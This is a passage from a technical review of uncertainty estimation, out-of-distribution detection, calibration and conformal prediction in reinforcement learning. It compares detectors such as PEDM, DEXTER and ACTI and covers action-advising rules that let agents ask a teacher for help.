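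Only the bootstrapped networks had uncertainty that fell in the training version over 10,000 episodes and stayed higher in the mirrored version throughout. The prior widened the gap between the two versions. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was higher in the training version than in the mirrored one. A threshold that worked early in training could therefore fail later.

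This is good evidence against dropout but weaker evidence for bootstrapping. The curves average uncertainty over whole episodes and then over 30 runs, which hides how much individual episodes overlap. The mirrored grid was also an easy case. The network received the target's position as a grid of zeros and ones, and the entries for the left half were always zero in training, so training never fitted their weights. An unfamiliar pit described by ordinary sensor readings would not activate unused inputs like these. Charpentier and colleagues also found ordinary ensembles about as poor as dropout at detecting random noise.

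*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes gravity in CartPole and in Pendulum, where a motor swings up a hanging rod and balances it. It also corrupts the images in Pong, for example with random noise and motion blur.

When a benchmark tries several variants of each method, reporting only the best result overstates every method's performance. Suppose all variants of a method have a true AUROC of 0.70, and measured values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of five measurements will average 0.79, and the best of 20 will average 0.85. The overstatement is largest for methods with many variants or erratic results, and erratic results are a defect in a safety device. Users also cannot obtain the best score in practice, because picking the best variant requires examples of anomalies that the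 agent has not yet encountered.

### Detectors that check what happens next

A value network can miss a change because it receives only the current state, or because it has learned to ignore anything that doesn't affect the return. Suppose gravity adds 0.2 to a falling object's speed at every step in training, and later adds 0.3. A speed of 1.0 occurs in both cases, so an ensemble of Q-networks gives the same estimates there, and so the same disagreement. But a dynamics model trained before the change predicts a next speed of 1.2, and the observed 1.3 reveals the change. A dynamics model must also predict every variable in the state, including those that don't affect reward.

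The value ensemble can still react to a change in gravity once the change has carried the agent into unusual states. Such a change might therefore be easier to detect in CartPole, where a trained agent keeps the pole nearly upright, than in Pendulum, where the rod swings through a wide range of angles even in normal operation.

The best-known detector based on dynamics is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. It scores a step as follows:

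1. Each network in the ensemble takes the state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state.
2. The detector draws several samples from each distribution.
3. Once the agent has acted, the detector measures the squared distance from each sample to the actual next state. The smallest distance is the score.

Taking the smallest distance makes the score tolerant of randomness that the networks have learned. If gusts of wind push a craft unpredictably, the predicted distributions are wide and some sample will probably land near the outcome. In calm air the distributions are narrow, so a deviation of the same size gives a high score. But the score can also be low in an unfamiliar state, where the networks' predictions may be so scattered that one is close to the outcome by luck. PEDM therefore measures how surprising an outcome is rather than epistemic uncertainty.

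Ensemble disagreement uses similar networks but measures how much their predictions differ. If three networks predict next speeds of 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 for the falling object, disagreement is low even though all three predictions are wrong under the new gravity. However, disagreement can be computed before the agent acts, while PEDM requires the result of the action.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that real faults are often correlated from one moment to the next. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, causes a run of similar errors, each of which may be too small to stand out. Their detector, DEXTER, therefore looks for patterns over time. For each state variable, it takes a window of the last ten values and computes 794 statistics, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between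 successive values. An isolation forest then splits the data at random until the new window is separated from the rest, which takes fewer splits if the window is unusual. DEXTER averages the resulting scores over all variables.

An extension, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence with a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

A_t is the current DEXTER score and Ā is its average in normal operation. If Ā = 0.40 and a fault raises the score to 0.45, the sum grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 0.9 on the 19th step. The effect of a brief fluctuation on the sum soon disappears.

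In their main test, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with noise that was independent at each step, then made the noise correlated over time. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 settings. PEDM averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the sensors and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. But after severe changes to the physics or the actions in CartPole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. PEDM's CUSUM version detected these severe changes within three steps. For minor changes, DEXTER was ahead in four of five cases. The researchers attribute this pattern to DEXTER's need for a longer window of data and suggest combining the two detectors.

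Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics to two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the rest:

similarity = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here, d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and s and σ are constants. A constant error of +1 in a sensor shifts the mean but leaves the similarity unchanged. A sensor frozen at an ordinary value raises the similarity to its maximum, s, and may leave the mean looking normal.

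On the correlated-noise tests, DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16 of 24 comparisons and equal in one. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM still did better on severe changes in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. Its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 in four of five cases, while DEEDEE's was 0.65 to 0.72 in all five. Simple statistics can therefore be enough to detect a fault that leaves a pattern in the observations, but a detector that checks the effect of each action is better when the physics changes abruptly.

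### Score drift

The tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE introduced the fault partway through an episode and compared scores after its onset with scores before it. This comparison is flawed because many scores change during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a lander's motion may be harder to predict near the ground than in free fall. Suppose a detector's score starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 per step in every episode. If a fault begins a third of the way through and has no effect, every score after it is still higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the score depends only on the time step. Starting the fault at a random step doesn't help, since the steps after it still come later in the episode.

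Matched-time evaluation removes this drift. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) pair each faulty episode with a clean twin that starts from the same random seed. They compare scores after the fault begins with the twin's scores at the same time steps. In the example above, the two sets of scores are identical and the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

Their first test used one DQN agent in LunarLander, eight detectors and nine faults. AUROC fell most, from 0.90 to 0.54, for a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from a similar one in the training data. Nearly all of that detector's apparent ability to detect faults therefore came from drift. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874, which was still the best average.

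The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault and that detector's average delay before its alarm. Each episode had 334 steps left when the fault began, and a missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
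| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings moved to a new range | Density of familiar states | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Scaling that builds up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

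Corrupted readings are easy to detect because their values are abnormal, but late readings are hard to detect because each one was normal a few steps earlier. Larger changes are also easier to detect. PEDM scored 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size and 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) followed this with a much larger matched-time study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared fifteen detectors in LunarLander, Acrobot, a simplified Breakout and three simulated walking or running robots. They trained ten agents per environment, using DQN for the first three environments and TD3, which trains separate policy and critic networks, for the robots. They kept every agent regardless of performance and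 counted each as one observation in the statistics, because episodes from the same agent are not independent.

They also fixed the severity of each fault before running any detector, so they could not choose levels that favoured a particular method. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 had a usable range of severities. Only four faults had one in all six environments, and the main ranking is based on these: random sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, readings moved to a new range, and a stuck actuator. The first three are edits to recorded observations, and the agent never acted on the edited readings.

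The study's new detector, ACTI, uses two models. The forward model predicts the change from a state and action to the next state, and the reverse model predicts the step back. ACTI scores a step in three stages:

1. It subtracts the log-likelihood of the backward step from that of the forward step.
2. It measures how far this difference lies from its clean average at the same time step, in standard deviations.
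3. It averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first AUROC column averages results for the four shared faults across all environments, and the second is for scaled-up movement in LunarLander. The last column gives, for the shared faults, the share of clean steps that would trigger a false alarm at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

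| Detector | What the score measures | AUROC, shared faults | AUROC, changed physics | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Unusual forward and reverse predictions, smoothed | 0.958 | 0.805 | 12.8% |
| PEDM | Smallest error in predicting the next state | 0.917 | 0.790 | 22.0% |
| Forward reconstruction error | One network's error in predicting the next state | 0.911 | 0.686 | 24.0% |
| DEXTER | Unusual patterns in recent observations | 0.905 | 0.737 | 20.6% |
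| Ensemble disagreement | Scatter of the predicted next states | 0.864 | 0.536 | 34.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average training state | 0.827 | 0.545 | 38.5% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Growth of the gap between similar trajectories | 0.630 | 0.558 | 82.9% |

ACTI came first, but the reverse model its designers expected to help made practically no difference to its AUROC and delayed alarms by about two steps. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version without it. At a medium severity, smoothing over 20 steps added 0.040 to ACTI's AUROC, about as much as its overall lead over PEDM, which had no smoothing. Smoothing PEDM's score might therefore close much of the gap. ACTI's speed is a clearer advantage, since it scored a step in about 2 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM and 18,000 for DEXTER.

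Ensemble disagreement ranked ninth, with a score of 0.864. Its networks predict next states rather than values, so this score does not show how well bootstrapped DQN or any other ensemble of Q-networks would do. Its near-chance score of 0.536 for scaled-up movement fits the falling-object example, because disagreement reflects whether a state and action are familiar and does not use the outcome. The ranking does not always hold, since disagreement outscored PEDM on the same fault in Breakout, 0.843 to 0.727.

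As a check, the researchers also took fault-free episodes, labelled the last two thirds of each "faulty", and compared scores before and after the imaginary onset. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, appeared to find an anomaly, while ensemble disagreement and DEXTER did not. But in the earlier OOD-RL-Bench test, ensemble disagreement had an AUROC of about 0.67 on clean LunarLander episodes, so a detector that passes the check across six environments can still drift in one of them.

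### What remains of the earlier rankings

Some earlier findings hold up well. PEDM is prone to drift, which could have inflated its scores in the DEXTER tests, but it still scored near chance on most forms of correlated noise, so that weakness is probably real. Its near-perfect results for severe changes in CartPole are also hard to attribute to drift, because the alarms came within three steps of the change.

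Small differences between detectors are much less reliable. In a pilot with one agent and the usual before-and-after comparison, giving the models the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten agents per environment, the gain was 0.010. DEEDEE's average lead over DEXTER on correlated noise was of the same order as the pilot's apparent gain. Neither matched-time study included DEEDEE.

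The matched-time studies don't rank the families of reinforcement learning methods, because they used DQN and TD3 agents only to generate episodes. Every detector they tested works from observations or from a separately trained model. Matched-time evaluation hasn't yet covered disagreement between Q-networks, randomised priors, the spread of a distributional agent's returns, the entropy of a policy, or any agent trained with PPO. An engineer could extend it to these by recording signals such as an agent's entropy or Q-value disagreement in the same pairs of episodes. So far, the evidence for preferring bootstrapped values to dropout comes mainly from a small gridworld.

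### Why an alarm is not yet a reason to ask

AUROC measures how well a score ranks steps, but a deferral rule also needs a threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. This kept false alarms rare, but alarms came an average of 272 steps after the fault began, or not at all. The ACTI study set thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores. PEDM's average delay there was 12.5 steps, but about 5% of clean steps raised an alarm, or 25 in a clean episode of 500 steps. The faults and environments also differed from those in OOD-RL-Bench, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference in delay. Conformal methods can set thresholds with a statistical guarantee, but they don't make a weak score more informative.

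Short delays can also be misleading. An alarm that sounds at random on 5% of steps would first sound an average of 20 steps after a fault begins. The average delay was 11 steps for ACTI, 27 for ensemble disagreement and 46 for DEXTER. The last two were slower than random alarms, probably in part because their false alarms come in clusters with long gaps between them. Their AUROCs show that their scores contain information, but the first alarm after a fault may be unrelated to it. In the LunarLander test with delayed readings, the fastest detector took 73 steps to raise the alarm and had an AUROC of only 0.533.

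The severity levels in the ACTI study also measure how much a fault alters the data or the executed actions, not whether the agent needs help. Edits to recordings cannot harm the agent's performance because they are made after the episode ends. Testing whether alarms come at useful moments requires an experiment in which somebody takes over, such as those that use the novelty detector Deep SVDD to trigger requests for help.

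The faults in these tests last until the end of the episode, which favours detectors that accumulate evidence. But many situations in which an agent should defer are brief. If an unfamiliar pit raises a novelty score from 1 to 10 for one step, the average over 20 steps rises only to 1.45. A detector tuned for lasting faults could miss the pit, and one that needs to observe the next state would react only after the agent had stepped forward.

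Finally, the expert may be no more able than the agent to handle the failure. A person who relies on the same frozen camera can't see the road either, and one who takes over a lander with a stuck engine can't control that engine either. Stopping or switching to a backup sensor may then be safer than handing over control. To choose between these responses, the system must identify what has failed, and a single novelty score doesn't show that.

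## Calibration measurements and how they fail under distribution shift

Calibration studies compare the uncertainty an agent states with the errors it makes, to test whether the size of its uncertainty score is right. Novelty benchmarks only measure how well the score ranks situations.

### Comparing stated and actual error

For Q-values, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose a state and an action, and record the agent's estimate of the Q-value and the standard deviation it attaches to that estimate.
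2. Put a simulator in that state, take the action, follow the agent's policy to the end and add up the discounted rewards. Repeat this many times to obtain reference returns.
3. Turn the estimate into intervals. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side, so an estimate of 50 with a standard deviation of 10 gives an interval from about 34 to 66.
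4. Over many cases, count how often the reference value lies inside the interval, and do the same for other levels, such as 50%.

An agent is overconfident if its 90% intervals contain fewer than 90% of the reference values.

What an uncertainty estimate should be compared with depends on the kind of uncertainty being tested. State A always pays either 0 or 100. After 1,000 visits, the agent estimates the average payout at about 50 with a standard error of 1.6, so its 90% interval is only about five points wide. That interval will usually contain the average payout but will never contain an individual one. An epistemic estimate should therefore be compared with the average of many rollouts, and the spread of returns predicted by a distributional agent with individual returns.

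The average needs enough rollouts to be a reliable reference. At state A, its standard error is 12.5 with 16 rollouts and 1.1 with 2,000. The rollouts also need to be random. Prasad (2026) explains in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* that copying a simulator usually copies its random number generator too, so every rollout replays the same future and the true return appears certain. Prasad made this mistake in a first audit of distributional agents and wrongly concluded that all the risk they predicted was false.

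### Ranking well without being calibrated

Suppose an agent's typical errors in four states are 1, 2, 5 and 50, and its uncertainty scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.5. The scores rank the states perfectly, but they are 100 times smaller than the errors, so a threshold of 10 never triggers a request for help. Another agent states the same 90% interval, plus or minus 20, in every state. If its errors are below 20 in the familiar 90% of states and above 20 in the unfamiliar 10%, its average coverage is exactly right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores are all equal.

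A threshold set in units of return, such as an expected error of 10, requires scores that are calibrated in unfamiliar states as well as on average. A threshold set at a percentile of recorded scores requires only that the scores rank states well, because multiplying every score by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100. But the scale must stay the same between recording and use, and further training can change it. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, had to choose a separate variance threshold for each control task, from 0.05 in Acrobot to 16 in LunarLander.

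### What the diagnostics found

Nuttall compared a bootstrapped ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a variance network, which outputs a variance along with its prediction. The first test was a regression problem with 2,000 points scattered around the line y = x by random noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 3, depending on x. The calibration error was the sum of the squared differences between stated and actual coverage over a set of confidence levels. If 50% intervals contain 20% of the points and 90% intervals contain 40%, those two levels contribute 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

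The variance network was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.003. Dropout had an error of 2.71 and the ensemble 5.35, and both were overconfident. But this test favours the variance network, because nearly all the uncertainty in the data is aleatoric. With 2,000 points, there is little doubt about the line itself, so even an ideal epistemic estimate would give intervals too narrow to contain most of the noisy points.

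Nuttall also tested Q-values, running 100 rollouts from the start state in four control tasks and comparing their returns with the estimates of trained DQN agents. But here none of the three methods was well calibrated, and most of the estimates understated the true uncertainty. In LunarLander the ensemble had an error of 1.11 and the variance network 5.66, although the variance network had the lower error in the regression. The agent passes through the start state in every episode, so it should be an easy case, and coverage could be much worse in unfamiliar states. Nuttall still suggests that calibration may matter less for requesting advice, since the variance network worked well as a trigger in experiments described in the next section.

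Coverage can also depend on how the agent collected its data. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 95% intervals for a table of Q-values approached 95% coverage as the data grew. In a larger environment, where the agent interpolated values between states, coverage reached about 94% when the exploration policy chose one action 80% or 85% of the time. When the policy chose that action 90% of the time, the intervals were badly overconfident, with coverage between 25% and 30% regardless of the amount of data.

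For distributional agents, Prasad checked the predicted return distributions at the states where they would change a cautious decision. The audit scores each state by averaging the gaps between matching quantiles of the agent's two best actions, then subtracting the gap between their means. If one action returns 0 or 10 and the other 4 or 6, the average gap is 4 and the means are equal, so the score is 4. The second action is better in the bad case and the first is better in the good case, so a cautious agent might prefer the second even if its mean were slightly lower. If the second action returned 2 or 12 instead, it would be better in both cases and the score would be 0.

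The audit covered 33 agents in three MinAtar games. They used C51, QR-DQN or IQN, a variant that can output any requested quantile. Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, 2,000 rollouts per action refuted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the method and the game. The correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was close to zero. In some Breakout states, the agent had lost the ball and every rollout gave the same return, yet the network predicted wide distributions that differed between actions.

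The audit seems sound. In a corridor with gambles of known size, it confirmed 97% of QR-DQN's predictions, and their correlation with the true values was 0.92. So QR-DQN can learn risk when the risk is simple and visible, but it did not do so in the games.

These results weaken the earlier case for using return spread to find hazards in familiar states. In Breakout, QR-DQN's lower quantiles identified the safer of two actions 81% of the time, against 44% for a rule that used only the mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Prasad found no way to tell from the agent alone which case applied. Averaging five networks reduced the false predictions but left the correlation near zero. Rescaling the predictions to fit held-out rollouts reduced the number of refuted predictions, but only by shrinking the largest ones until the agent no longer predicted any real trade-off. Rescaling can therefore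 help an agent pass a calibration check by removing the information that a deferral rule would need.

### Collapse, leakage and stale estimates

Diaz-Bone and colleagues at ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems looked for the causes of such failures in their study of value uncertainty. In the toy problem described earlier, standard random priors didn't stop ensemble members from agreeing between clusters of data. The researchers plotted these priors and found that they were nearly straight lines. A network that learns to cancel a straight line at three clusters also cancels it in between, so no disagreement remains there.

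The cosine priors that solved the problem are function-space priors. The engineer specifies how quickly the random function may vary with distance, here through the length ℓ, instead of drawing random weights and accepting whatever functions result. Cosine waves bend between the clusters, so cancelling them at the data doesn't cancel them elsewhere.

The researchers also tested the estimates on eight standard regression datasets, withholding the middle third of one input's range as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Their AUROC counted only OOD points with larger errors than 90% of the familiar points, so it measured how well the estimates detected novelty that harmed the prediction. The correlation is between estimated uncertainty and actual error.

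| Method | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation, eight datasets | Correlation, toy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Standard random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

On the real datasets, the ensemble was the worst at finding unfamiliar points, although its uncertainty tracked error best. Its correlation with error was 0.304, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in error. Neither measure strictly tests calibration, because multiplying every uncertainty by 100 would leave both unchanged.

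In reinforcement learning, the random prior also distorts the reward that the trainable network learns from. If γ = 0.9 and the prior is 2 in the current state and 3 in the next, a reward of 1 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. Using three networks, as described earlier, prevents this by keeping the reward separate from the prior.

To test it, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained cart-pole policy and trained only the value networks, for two million steps. They then varied the pole's angular velocity in six configurations and compared the predicted values with averages of 16 rollouts. They classed the third of states the policy visited most as familiar and the third it visited least as out-of-distribution (OOD). Ordinary temporal-difference learning gave nearly the same uncertainty in all states. With separate networks, uncertainty fell in frequently visited states and stayed high in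 rare ones, which explains the better AUROC and error correlation mentioned earlier.

Results were more mixed for a simulated running robot. Separation improved both measures only when ℓ was at least 2.5. At small ℓ, ordinary learning also greatly overestimated the value of the initial state. In cart-pole, both methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited region. The researchers caution that their uncertainty bands are not calibrated intervals.

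The study's remaining problem is that networks can lose the ability to adapt. As an agent explores, the unfamiliar region moves, so the network that carries novelty back to earlier states has to keep learning new targets. Over time, more and more of its units become nearly inactive. The remedy is a soft reset, which moves the weights θ part of the way towards a fresh random set θ₀ at regular intervals:

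θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

With λ = 0.5, each reset moves every weight halfway to its reset value. In a U-shaped maze, an agent with these resets followed the novelty signal into the second corridor, while an agent without them stayed in the part it had already explored. The resets apply only to the exploration policy and the network that carries novelty back, so the agent keeps what it has learned about reward. If a deferring agent keeps learning after deployment, its score could similarly lag behind what it currently knows.

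DEVOTE, the agent that combines these remedies, matched or outperformed the other exploration methods in five environments. Its designers chose ℓ for each environment based on preliminary runs, using 1 in three environments and 7.5 in the other two. The designer of a deferring agent can't do such runs in situations nobody has anticipated.

### Why networks are confident where they have no data

One general cause is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and in each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of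 one option approaches 1.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's softmax confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction, provided that no two outputs have identical slopes within a region where the network is linear. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't prevent this. If the constant is 10, the network reaches the same confidence once the gaps between logits are ten times as large. The theorem concerns classifiers, but a policy network with ReLU units and a softmax over actions has the same form. The theorem doesn't directly cover camera images, because their pixel values have a limited range.

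Other designs avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a network built from radial basis functions centred on the training points assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from every point. They also trained ordinary image classifiers to give equal probabilities on random noise, which lowered confidence on unrelated images too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data. In a policy network, a similar output could serve as the request for help.

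The same geometry can help an ensemble of Q-networks. If two members have slopes of 1.9 and 2.1 in the outermost region, their predictions differ by about 20 at a distance of 100. Ensembles of ReLU networks should therefore often disagree very far from the data. The gaps between clusters are harder, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues found the ensembles confident there.

Another cause is that a network may discard the information that would reveal a new situation. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes encoders that map unfamiliar inputs close to the features of familiar ones. No score computed from the features can then separate the two. Training on reward does little to preserve details that never affected reward, and a later section describes a PPO agent whose features did not register a missing coin. The paper limits how much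 the encoder may shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps the features smooth enough to generalise. But the lower limit also preserves differences that don't matter to the task, such as a new wall colour.

Moving targets are a cause specific to reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how errors spread when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The maximum in the Bellman target can select an action that is missing from the dataset, so no data correct its value. Suppose the network values that action at 100 when it is worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and no intermediate rewards, the state-action pair before it gets a value of 90 instead of 9, and the pair before that gets 81 instead of 8.1. As in the earlier chain example, a score that measures only the novelty of the current step would miss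 these errors. Prasad also suspects that learned targets from a changing policy are a cause, since all three distributional methods in the audit use them.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction repairs an interval without repairing the network. The engineer sets aside n calibration cases with known outcomes, records the size of the prediction error in each and sorts the errors. For a coverage of 1 − α, the new interval extends to each side of the prediction by the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up. The guarantee is

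P(outcome inside interval) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose nine calibration errors are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. For 90% coverage, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the ninth smallest error (10 × 0.9 = 9), which is 12. For 80% coverage, it is plus or minus the eighth smallest, which is 8. The method works with any network, however badly calibrated, because a new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the largest.

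That argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks it. If a change in physics made every error ten times as large, only one of the nine errors above would still be 12 or less, and coverage would fall from 90% to about 11%. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training language models, proves that coverage falls at worst in proportion to the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. When the distributions don't overlap, the proof guarantees no coverage.

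An agent's own actions can break exchangeability even if the environment stays the same, because successive states depend on one another and a change of policy leads to different states. For example, a car might calibrate its error estimates at low speed, where errors are small, and therefore drive faster, into situations where errors are larger. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) treats such feedback as a shift that can continue at every step. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating a system's safety margins may invalidate their guarantee, because the new control policies change future errors. Deferral also creates feedback, because if an expert takes over in every difficult state, later calibration data will contain only the states the agent handled itself.

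Several methods correct calibration for distribution shift, but each relies on a condition that unfamiliar situations tend to violate. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the intervals to allow for a moderate shift, but this requires knowing in advance how large the shift can be. Reweighting gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble those in deployment. If a kind of state makes up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of deployment, each such case gets a weight of 5. Reweighting can't help with a kind of state that is absent from the calibration data, because there are no cases to reweight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are also hard to estimate when a state has many dimensions.

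Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, adapted reweighting to returns. Their method adds up k observed rewards and draws the rest of the return from a learned distribution, since no finite recording contains an endless return. It then samples calibration steps at random, according to their weights, to reduce the dependence between neighbours. In the limit of many calibration cases, coverage is at least

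1 − α − (half the average error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏ·W)

where L is the highest density of the true return distribution and W measures the error in the learned one. With perfect weights, L = 0.1, W = 1 and γ = 0.8, a 90% interval has a guaranteed coverage of only 50% for k = 1 and 64% for k = 5.

Actual coverage was much better than these worst cases. In two small simulated environments, the intervals covered close to 90% of returns, while plain quantiles from a distributional method covered too few. But the shifts were mild; in one, the probability of moving between two states changed from 0.4 to 0.5. When the policy changes, the theorem also requires that the old policy took every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover untried actions, for which an agent would most need help.

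### What a guaranteed detector guarantees

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies the conformal idea to novelty detection. Its detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a few numbers, then reconstructs it using those numbers and the current state. Reconstruction should work best for transitions that were common in training. The detector raises an alarm when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold taken from errors on familiar transitions.

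In four control tasks, the detector from Prashant and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 for rarely visited or highly unpredictable states in the training environment. A detector based on value uncertainty, from Sedlmeier and colleagues, did nearly as well, at 0.76 to 0.88. When physical parameters such as gravity changed, the first detector scored 0.70 to 0.86 and value uncertainty scored 0.38 to 0.67. This supports the earlier argument that a value network can miss a change in physics. However, Prashant and colleagues deliberately count very random transitions as OOD, so part of their detector's success could come from flagging randomness.

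They state that the detector has a guaranteed true positive rate of 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction of familiar errors at or below the threshold. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 familiar errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest. Errors on unfamiliar transitions exceed it at least 95% of the time if they tend to be no smaller than familiar errors, but 95% of familiar errors exceed it too. For a single network, the guarantee therefore means only that unfamiliar transitions raise an alarm at least as often as familiar ones, which a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 also achieves.

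Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector still flags 77% of familiar transitions if the errors are independent. The requirement also weakens the guarantee, because each network may miss 5% of unfamiliar transitions. If the networks miss different ones, the detector catches only 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate. Their AUROC results don't test the guarantee, which applies to only one threshold.

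Calibration on familiar data can limit how often an agent asks for help needlessly. With a threshold near the 95th percentile of uncertainty scores on familiar data, at most 5% of new familiar cases will trigger a request on average, as long as they are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The designer can then check whether an expert has time to handle those requests. But the designer doesn't know what share of unfamiliar situations the same threshold will catch, because there is no representative sample of them.

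## Experiments on asking a teacher during training

Many help-seeking experiments use action advising, in which a learning agent (the student) may ask a more capable agent (the teacher) which action to take in the current state. The student takes that action and learns from the outcome as usual, and a budget limits how often it can ask. The student and teacher need only share a set of actions and a way to communicate, so a person could be the teacher, but in nearly all of these experiments the teacher is a program.

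The simplest rules for using the budget don't take uncertainty into account. In early advising, the student asks at every step until the budget runs out. In random advising, it asks at each step with a fixed probability, usually 0.5, until the budget runs out. In importance advising, the teacher decides when to help and gives advice when its Q-values for the best and worst actions are far apart. That gap measures how much a mistake would reduce the expected return, but not whether the student is about to make one. The teacher also has to watch every step.

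### Asking when the value estimates disagree

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a rule called RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice), which uses the student's own uncertainty. The student has several output heads, as in bootstrapped DQN, and computes

μ(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ Var(Q(s, a))

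μ(s) is the variance of the heads' estimates for each action, averaged over all |A| actions. The student asks when μ(s) passes a threshold and the teacher is available. If there are two actions, with variances of 0.4 and 586, μ(s) is about 293. The average gives every action equal weight, so disagreement about an action that every head ranks last can trigger a request.

The rule also works for agents with separate policy and critic networks. The critic gets several heads, and the variance of the heads' state-value estimates replaces the average over actions.

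Da Silva and colleagues compared RCMP with no advice, random advice and importance advising. Nuttall later wrote that RCMP also beat early advising, but the original experiments did not include that rule. In a small grid with holes, where the teacher followed the optimal policy, RCMP tied with importance advising for the best result. It used less advice because it stopped asking once its heads agreed, while the other two advice rules used the whole budget. In Pong, with a trained agent as teacher, RCMP beat all three alternatives and again asked less. The size of its lead in Pong is uncertain because the experiment had 20 runs and the plots show only 60% confidence bands. Still, RCMP outperformed random advice with fewer requests, as one would expect if its uncertainty signal is useful.

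### Three estimates on four tasks

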